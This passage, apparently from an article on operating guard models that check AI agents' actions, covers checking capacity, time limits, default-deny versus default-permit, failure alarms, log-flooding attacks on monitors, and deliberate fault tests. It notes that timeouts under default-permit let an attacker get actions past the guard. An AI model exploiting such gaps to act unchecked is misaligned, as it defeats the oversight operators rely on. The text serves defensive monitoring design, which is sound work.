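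| Arrangement | No limit on checking time | Checks stop after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 1% | 25% |
| Two guards | 3% | 75% |

Adding a second guard triples the share the system can handle, while a 10-second limit raises it 25-fold. Waiting times would become long well before these thresholds, as they do with human reviewers. The time limit also works only if the operator has chosen a sensible default for the checks it stops. Those requests fail under default-deny while the other agents continue, whereas default-permit keeps the guard available to everyone but means the attacker can get past it.

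Finally, an operator needs an alarm for checks that fail or don't run. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 actions an hour and its overseer normally fails on 0.1 percent of them, or about one an hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in an hour is about 1 in 9 million. Random faults would therefore hardly ever set off an alarm with a threshold of ten an hour. Real failures often come in clusters, but a cluster usually means an outage, which somebody should investigate anyway.

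Under default-permit, this alarm is not enough, because an attacker may need only one unchecked action. The system should also record each action that went ahead unchecked, so that somebody can review it soon afterwards. Under default-deny, the same records help the operator see whether one user or document is causing most of the failures.

Attackers can also target the monitor's records. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker could fill a monitor's disk with trivial events until it had no space for real ones. Grouping repeated events and storing the records on a separate machine would make this harder.

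An operator can also cause failures deliberately to test whether the alarm works and which default really applies. Suricata has options for simulating lost packets, exhausted memory and data that it can't interpret, although they require a special build. A similar test for an AI overseer could make the guard model time out on a harmless action, then check whether the action ran and whether anyone received an alert.
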